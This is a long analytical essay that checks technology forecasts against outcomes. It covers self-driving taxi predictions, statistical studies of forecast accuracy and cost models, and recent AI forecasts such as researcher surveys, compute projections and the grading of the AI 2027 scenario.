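Whether Google's forecast came true on time depends on what counts as experiencing a self-driving car. In 2017, five years after co-founder Sergey Brin made the forecast, Waymo invited families in Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee at the wheel. The forecast was on time if those rides count. If the car has to be empty when it arrives, the forecast was about three years late, which is still the smallest miss in the table.

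Outside observers could be just as optimistic. According to MarkLines, an Intel representative told a conference that level 3 automation on motorways and level 4 on local roads would arrive around 2020.

### Driverless taxis in service

The next public service after Phoenix was Cruise's, which opened in San Francisco in February 2022. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

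Waymo kept growing. The table gives the companies' own figures, which they do not count in the same way.

| Operator | Date | Places | Vehicles | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | Six US metropolitan areas | About 3,000 | Over 400,000 a week |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | October 2025 | 22 cities, mostly in China, including some test sites | Over 1,000 | Over 250,000 a week at its peak |
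| Pony.ai | End of 2025 | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen | 1,159 | Not given weekly |
| Tesla | January 2026 | Austin | A small fleet, a few cars with no employee inside | Not given |

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. It also sells rides around San Francisco, but those cars have an employee in the driver's seat, so they count as ordinary taxis in this comparison.

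Waymo is the only operator with a large published safety record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, with or without passengers. The company calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash reports are public and earlier versions of the analysis appeared in a scientific journal. There is now strong evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they operate. There is much less evidence about snow, country roads or other companies' cars.

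These services are still small compared with earlier plans. In March 2018 Waymo said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Eight years later, it was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day. In the first nine months of 2025 its cars covered roughly 75 million miles, about 0.003% of all miles driven in the United States.

### Rare events

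Most driving is easy, and engineers had cars that could do it by about 2010. The hard part is handling unusual situations, which are individually rare but common in total. California requires companies to report how often their test drivers take over. Waymo's drivers took over once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 11,017 miles in 2018. People who watched this ninefold improvement over three years understandably expected driverless cars soon.

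But American drivers go about 500,000 miles between crashes that the police record. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of the takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Even so, the gap suggests that a car can seem nearly perfect on a demonstration ride and still be far from needing no driver. A visitor who rode 50 miles in the 2015 car would have had a 96% chance of seeing no takeover.

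Rare events still cause problems after launch. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat unlit traffic lights as four-way stops, but so many sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that some blocked the road, and the company paused its service.

### Proving that a car is safe

A company can build a safe car long before it can prove that it is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a chance *r* of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about

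e^(−*rn*).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, a fleet must drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%. That happens when *rn* is about 3, so

*n* = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance required to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a single death would increase that distance. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, less than half the distance required. That was enough to compare injury rates because injuries are far more common than deaths.

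Companies must either wait for proof of safety or gather it while carrying passengers. They mostly launched in a small operating domain on weaker evidence and then expanded that domain, which explains some of the gap between the first service and wide use. The European roadmaps had correctly listed validation as an unsolved problem, though nobody estimated how many years it would take to solve.

### Cost and permission

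The cost of running a driverless taxi includes its sensors and computers, its share of the software costs, detailed maps, depots, cleaning, and staff who help cars remotely. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the continued slow deployment to the high costs of developing software, setting up infrastructure and expanding. The vehicles are getting cheaper. Baidu put the price of its latest model at about $28,000 in 2024, less than many ordinary cars.

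Companies often blame regulators, and rules do differ from place to place. In California, one state agency issues permits for driverless cars and another decides whether companies may charge passengers. New York's law has long required a human driver. An operator ready to open in both states may be able to open in only one.

Arizona's governor invited self-driving companies in 2015 and imposed very few rules, but the first public driverless service still took another five years. A lack of permission therefore explains little of the delay before the first service, though it explains more of the slow spread since then. Approval also depends partly on the companies, which have to apply for it. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year if regulators approved. When the year ended, Tesla had not applied for the permit it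 would need to run cars without a driver in California.

### A sceptic's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought these promises were far too optimistic. On January 1, 2018, he published his own predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | No earlier than | Result |
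|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs in October 2020; San Francisco in 2022 |
| Similar services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that go from any point to any other within a limited area | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024, on an ordinary reading |
| Similar limited services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet due |

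The first prediction was wrong by at most three months. It was made only weeks after General Motors had promised a large-scale launch for 2019. The third was about eight years too pessimistic, because anyone with the app has been able to call a Waymo across San Francisco at any hour since June 2024.

Brooks has objected in his updates that cars with remote human helpers are not truly driverless. The objection has some merit, since Cruise had about 1.5 operations staff for each car in 2023, the *New York Times* reported. But Waymo's helpers respond to requests from the car and do not steer it. The prediction still counts as a miss under the rule that only published conditions count, because Brooks's original wording did not exclude cars with remote helpers.

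Predictions of this form are also safer than they look, because they fail only if something happens before the predicted date. A forecaster could get a perfect record by choosing 2100 for every prediction. Brooks deserves credit mainly because his dates were soon enough to be risky and he published them when the opposite view was popular.

Other cautious forecasters also have a mixed record. In *Road map for developing road operator core business utilising connectivity and automation* (August 2020), Kulmala, Ulrich and colleagues wrote that many earlier forecasts for Europe had "turned out to be too optimistic". They expected the first self-driving taxis to carry a safety operator. Six weeks later Waymo opened its service in Phoenix without one, although their forecast was for Europe, where it has held up better. They also cite the engineer Steven Shladover's view that full automation will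 not be available until after 2070, which it is too early to judge. An analyst quoted in 2021 by CTA, an electronics trade association, correctly expected no level 5 cars for private buyers before 2026.

### Somewhere or anywhere

The same forecast can be right or wrong depending on the domain the scorer has in mind.

| Meaning of "self-driving" | When it arrived | A forecast of 2020 was |
|---|---|---|
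| A taxi with no driver, open to the public in one place | October 2020 | Right |
| Such taxis across several large American cities | 2024–25 | About four or five years early |
| One in a hundred new cars in Europe at level 4 | Not yet | At least six years early |
| A car that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | At least six years early, perhaps by decades |

Companies had good reason to leave the domain vague, since buyers and investors could then imagine the widest domain while engineers worked on the narrowest. A fair scorer should use the meaning the audience would have taken from the announcement. Lyft's "majority" of rides and General Motors' "large scale" clearly meant more than one suburb.

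Forecasts for wider use have become more cautious. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) found that studies published before 2019 were more optimistic than recent ones. In its own scenarios, level 4 reaches 1% of new registrations in the EU between 2030 and 2040, and the slowest scenario has no date for level 5. The World Economic Forum expects large numbers of driverless taxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, and level 4 in only about 4% of new private cars.

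One bold forecast from the optimistic years is still unresolved. In 2017 James Arbib and Tony Seba predicted that by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval, driverless electric fleets would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by car. Aigner and colleagues chose not to build on this forecast because they could not say which year would count as widespread approval. Without a clear approval date, the forecast's defenders will also be able to restart the ten-year period.

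### Answers to the four questions

| Question | European roadmaps | Company promises |
|---|---|---|
| What was the condition? | New laws, safety tests, infrastructure and mass production, nearly all without thresholds | None in five of seven; approval somewhere and continued progress in the other two |
| Did it hold? | Research money came; the law for level 3 on motorways was in place by 2023, that for level 4 only in part | Money was plentiful, and some states allowed driverless cars |
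| Did the outcome arrive on time? | Level 3 came a year or two late and only at lower speeds; at the start of 2026 no European city had a large driverless taxi service | No, except for Google's on a generous reading |
| Was the stated link right? | Too optimistic for motorways; not fully tested for cities | Too optimistic where there was one |

Ford's self-driving forecast for 2021 counts as a miss, even if it assumed continued investment. Ford set the budget itself, and the date had already passed when it closed its self-driving unit in 2022. Its chief executive explained that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", which is a judgement about the technology, not about a shortage of money.

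## Statistical studies of many technology forecasts

The five cases cannot show how often technology roadmaps come true, because all five are famous, and a roadmap usually becomes famous by succeeding or failing strikingly. Suppose experts publish 200 roadmaps and 60 meet their dates. Historians cover one in three of the successes and one in twenty of the failures. A reader will find 20 successes and 7 failures, and may conclude that about three-quarters of roadmaps succeed, when the true figure is 30%. If historians prefer stories of failure, the reader would underestimate the success rate instead.

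Five cases are also a very small sample. Even if someone had drawn them at random and two had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 85%. Case histories are still the best way to learn why a date slipped, but measuring a success rate requires a large collection of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Several researchers have collected technology forecasts and calculated how often they succeeded. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, the success rates range from 14% to 76%, partly because the researchers counted different things as success. None of them recorded whether the forecasts' conditions were met.

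### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Eight technologists later rated these forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

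About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright thinks this is because the costs of these technologies were already falling steadily in 1967 while their capabilities rose. That seems plausible, and it fits the chip makers' good record of forecasting feature size. But some of the computing forecasts were also easy. "Pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify how many businesses, so it was easier to fulfil than the forecast of hibernation. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 what they expected, so there is no way to tell how much skill the list required.

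Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they had given each forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. They might have disputed this reading, since they also deny in their book that they are trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future".

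### Getting the date right

Albright's panel judged whether predicted events had happened by 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also checked the timing of about 300 forecasts. They allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

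By this test, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts, including the type of technology and the country of origin. Only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

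Carie Mullins, a member of the team, then extended the work to 1,055 verified forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts had found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to check, so about half remained unverified. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

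In 2018 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned another study, limited to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, taken from 16 documents. Under the same 30% rule, 35% of all the forecasts and 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

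| Method | Verified forecasts | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Forecasts based on numerical trends were again the most accurate, but the choice of document may matter as much as the method. A NASA study that used numerical trends got 68% of its forecasts right, while a United Nations study of agriculture that also used them got 20%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single strange RAND report of 1964, which predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The results for expert forecasts are therefore weak evidence about experts in general.

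Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed about 21% of the time, but expert opinion did slightly worse than that. The statistical test could only show that a method was clearly worse than guessing, which expert opinion was not. The 21% figure is also rather artificial, since it assumes that an event is equally likely in any of 59 years.

The study also concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened, and just 236 had. A forecast of a breakthrough in 1990 is left out if the breakthrough still hasn't happened, although that is the clearest kind of optimism. The fusion forecasts would have looked much better if those that hadn't come true were left out in the same way.

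The analysts also could not verify 326 of the forecasts that seemed specific enough to check. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of these had failed and 63% if all had succeeded.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five authors, one of them a novelist, who wrote between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, giving partial credit for those that were partly true. The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did best. Statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

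Their test was much easier, however. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any developed country had a system that was fully tested, on sale or in experimental use. Technologies that arrived early also counted. A weapon predicted in 1996 for 2020 that appeared in 2005 would be a success under this test but a failure under the 30% rule, which would require it to appear between about 2013 and 2027. The gap between 76% and 14% is therefore partly due to different definitions of success.

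Kott and Perconti published their results two years before the forecasts' deadline, which could have made the score slightly too low. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. A defence ministry that plans around correct forecasts can still be surprised by a weapon they omit.

### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from any of this work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he says that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and usually had no reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which might be right or wrong depending on whether that means thousands of people or billions.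 He also doubts the comparisons with random guesses, and usually no simple rival forecast exists to use instead.

These are good reasons not to use the studies to rank forecasters or methods, but I think the studies still support two rougher conclusions. Forecasts about computing did better than those about other fields in three studies with different judges and tests. In both studies that required an approximate date, most forecasts more than ten years ahead missed it, though the unverified forecasts could in principle change that result for Mullins's sample.

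Better-designed evidence comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead, using questions with clear answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped even in the short run. If technology is similar, the accuracy of a roadmap's early milestones is a useful guide to how much to trust its later dates.

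### Costs as a random walk

Numerical forecasts avoid several of these problems, because anyone can repeat them on past data and measure the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They used a model called a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

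*y* this year = *y* last year + *μ* + *n*,

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. For solar panels *μ* is −0.10, so the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year.

In a random walk, unlike a straight line drawn through the data, shocks last. After an unusually expensive year, a random-walk forecast starts from the new, higher cost, whereas a straight-line forecast returns to the line.

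The forecast takes the latest cost and applies the average past drift. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, or because the past drift was a poor estimate of the true one. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes and *τ* the number of years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

*K* × √[ (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) ].

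The *τ* inside the brackets comes from accumulating shocks and the *τ*²/*m* from the uncertain drift, which matters more and more at long range.

For solar panels, *K* is 0.15 and *m* is 33. Ten years ahead, the expression under the square root is 32/30 × (10 + 100/33), or 13.9. Its square root is 3.73, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.56. Since *e*^0.56 is about 1.75, the cost will typically be within a factor of 1.75 of the forecast. Panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, so the middle forecast for 2023 was $0.30 and the typical range was $0.17 to $0.53.

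In the data, years of fast improvement tend to follow one another, so errors grow faster than this formula implies. The last column of the table uses the correction that Farmer and Lafond chose to match the errors they observed.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast per watt | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, related shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | Factor of 1.17 | Factor of 1.17 |
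| 5 | $0.50 | Factor of 1.45 | Factor of 1.63 |
| 10 | $0.30 | Factor of 1.75 | Factor of 2.12 |
| 20 | $0.11 | Factor of 2.41 | Factor of 3.30 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from various past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and the corrected formula predicted the size of the errors well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the model predicted.

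The study's main weakness is that it dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This selection was possible only with the full history. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so the formula probably understates the error for a young technology that may not keep improving.

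### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts are less accurate over longer time horizons, but Mullins found almost no difference in 2018. In Mullins's study, success rates were 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that.

The 30% rule may help to explain the flat result, because it allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. In the solar example with independent shocks, the typical error ten years ahead is 0.56. The cost falls by 0.10 a year, so this error equals about 5.6 years of progress, or 56% of the horizon. Twenty years ahead, the error equals 8.8 years but only 44% of the horizon, so forecasts could score better under a proportional rule even though their dates are less accurate.

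This can't be the whole explanation, because Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a sharp fall. Their success rate for long-range technology forecasts was also less than half the 37% in Mullins's sample. Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may account for some of the difference. In any case, the error in years matters to anyone planning around a date, and it is larger for longer forecasts.

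### When experts expected too little

Experts were too optimistic about fusion and self-driving cars, but forecasts of energy costs have often been too pessimistic. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert surveys with simple models, some based on time trends and others on how much of a technology had been installed. They checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. Six technologies and one target year are a small sample, and a single change of this kind could have affected most of the technologies at once.

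Solar power is the best-known example. The International Energy Agency's 2010 solar roadmap envisaged about 200 gigawatts of panels worldwide by 2020, and a price of $1,800 per kilowatt for large installations. Global capacity passed 200 gigawatts in 2015 and was over 700 by 2020, when large installations cost about $880 per kilowatt. Other forecasts also underestimated how fast costs would fall. Solar costs fell by about 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. Rupert Way and colleagues reported in 2022 that the average fall across 2,905 projections from large energy models was 2.6% a year for that period, and that none was more than 6%.

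Even the random walk model greatly underestimated the fall in solar panel prices. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about $0.10 a watt, compared with the model's middle forecast of $0.27. The actual price was still within the model's 95% range, and many of the factories were selling at a loss.

The agency's roadmap for electric cars, updated in 2011, aimed for batteries at $300–400 per kilowatt-hour by 2020 and expected sales of at least five million plug-in cars that year. The average battery price in 2020 was about $140 per kilowatt-hour, even though only about three million plug-in cars were sold.

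Expert forecasts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Solar panels and batteries are famous partly because they beat the forecasts, so the same selection problem makes them poor evidence that experts generally underestimate progress.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

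None of the four studies of written forecasts recorded whether conditions were met. Albright's scale had no rating for a forecast whose condition had failed, and Fye and colleagues did not include such failures among the nine attributes they tested. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "Because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions, so a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 "if sufficient progress is made in research Z" became a plain statement that it would be available.

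The published success rates are based on whether forecasts came true, even if they depended on conditions that were not met. For example, Kahn and Wiener forecast the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The American government was then testing such explosives in Project Plowshare, but it ended the programme in 1977 amid concerns about radioactive contamination, cost and public opposition. A careful roadmap would have listed public permission as a condition, and a scorer might then have excluded the forecast instead of counting it as a failure. Without knowing how many failed forecasts had unmet conditions, nobody can say whether conditional forecasts succeed 40% or 80% of the time when their conditions hold.

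An experience curve forecasts a technology's cost on the condition that production reaches a certain level. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested such curves using the production that actually followed. In most cases, their errors were in the same direction as those of a simple time trend and of similar size. Knowing actual production therefore helped surprisingly little, probably because production of most technologies grows fairly steadily and can largely be predicted from the date.

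For solar power it would have added more, because countries built far more than the 2010 roadmap assumed. The world had about 15 gigawatts of panels in 2008, when large installations cost $4,000 per kilowatt. The roadmap assumed 3.7 doublings, to 200 gigawatts, and a price of $1,800, which implies a fall of about 19% per doubling. The actual total reached about 700 gigawatts, or 5.6 doublings, which at the same rate would have lowered the price to about $1,200. The difference between $1,800 and $1,200 is input error. The actual price was about $730 in 2008 dollars, and the remaining gap is response error, because each doubling cut the price by more than the agency had assumed. By this rough calculation, underestimating how many panels countries would install caused a little over half of the miss.

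## AI roadmaps and forecasts scored so far

Most AI forecasts are only a few years old, so people can still check their conditions one by one. Many predict separately how much money and computing power developers will have and what AI will be able to do as a result, which makes it easier to distinguish input error from response error. So far, forecasts of investment have been about right or too low, and forecasts of mathematical ability have been far too cautious. Forecasts of programming ability in 2025 were somewhat too optimistic. The most important forecasts, of when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, mostly give dates between 2027 and the early 2030s.

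### A public plan that private money overtook

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) resembles the early genome and fusion plans. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work for two associations of computer scientists, drawing the technical content from three workshops. The group asked the government for national research centres with ten years of funding, each large enough for about 100 professors, 200 engineers and 500 students.

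Starting in 2020, the National Science Foundation set up more than 25 AI institutes, but it gave most of them about $20 million over five years, or about $4 million a year. Employing 200 engineers would alone cost perhaps $40 million a year, so the condition was met only in small part.

The roadmap's final goals are not due until about 2039, but some of what it called for already exists. One of its workshops covered natural interaction between people and machines, and by the end of 2023 about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The planners were right that progress would take far more money than universities had, but private companies paid for ChatGPT, so the money did not have to come from the government.

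### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people. The respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The table shows the years by which they gave this a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply | Every occupation |
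|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so the dates in the last two columns should be nearly the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected their answers a great deal. The two dates are easy to confuse, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives 2047, the answer about tasks, as the date for "every job".

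Researchers' forecast date for tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved greatly in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers may have been reacting more to products they could try themselves than to the trend in language model performance.

The condition has held so far, and the main dates are decades away. Some of the shorter forecasts are due or have come true early. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and it could do so by 2023. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could download a language model and train it further without help. AI agents were doing this routinely by the autumn of 2026.

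### Too slow on mathematics, too fast on programming

The forecasts that most underestimated AI progress were about mathematics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score is therefore 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

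The tournament had four questions about AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to what actually happened, and the experts had given about 25%.

Programming forecasts from early 2025 erred in the other direction. They were about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Result |
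|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | An AI system solved most of the December 2025 paper |
| Best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, in June 2022 | 2021 | 13% | 50% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Early 2025 | 88% | 81% |

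The last forecast comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the survey. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so they were not optimistic about everything.

The programming forecasts were also wrong by less than a year. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%. The Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years. One likely reason is that in 2024 developers learned to train models at scale on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this method suits mathematics especially well. Anyone extrapolating from the language models of 2021 or 2022 would have missed this change.

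### Forecasts of computing power and money

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that developers could carry out by 2030, considering four possible limits separately. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
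| Latency | 10³¹ |

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish one training step before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass between chips however many chips there are. The lowest of the limits determines the largest possible run, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate they would go from GPT-4's size in early 2023 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could continue until 2030.

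This forecast covers inputs and does not specify what a model of that size could do. It is conditional on developers being willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track in late 2026 because companies no longer publish their training figures. The trend implies a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations by April 2026. One outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, announced that month, is around 10²⁷. If that guess is right, the forecast is roughly on schedule.

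Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted both inputs and results in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He estimated that computing power for training grew about threefold a year and that better methods were equivalent to another threefold increase each year. Together, these give a gain of about 10,000-fold from 2023 to 2027, before counting improvements such as letting models use tools. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, provided the trends held.

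His spending and revenue forecasts have been fairly accurate. He put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $500 billion, and early that year Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend around $650 billion, mostly on data centres. He calculated that if recent growth continued, a company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. According to *Financial Times* figures collected by Willison (2026), Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. Their combined rate was therefore above $100 billion, though neither company had reached that level alone.

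Revenue growth has also been speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year.

The deadline for the forecast about AI researchers is the end of 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions in the middle of the year and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. The scorecard says the essays predicted human-level AI by 2027, but their wording, "strikingly plausible", is a weaker claim that will be hard to prove wrong whatever happens.

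### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It describes one possible course of events, and its conditions are part of the story. For example, companies keep buying chips and governments do not stop them. When it was published, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already put his median date for this automation of programming in 2028, later than in the scenario.

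AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's many checkable numbers with what happened in the first nine months and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the inputs were close to the predictions. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the largest single training run may not have grown since February 2025. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted.

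The larger errors were about what AI could do. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI also sped up research less than expected.

At 65% of the forecast pace, the story's 32 months from publication to superintelligence become 49, which moves superintelligence from December 2027 to about May 2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of programming was 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

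By November the *AI 2027* scenario looked more accurate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Its main conclusion, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz considers this "several months ahead" of the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

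Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speedup is a factor of 2, the part due to AI is about 1.8, which would put the scenario roughly on schedule. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. But AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

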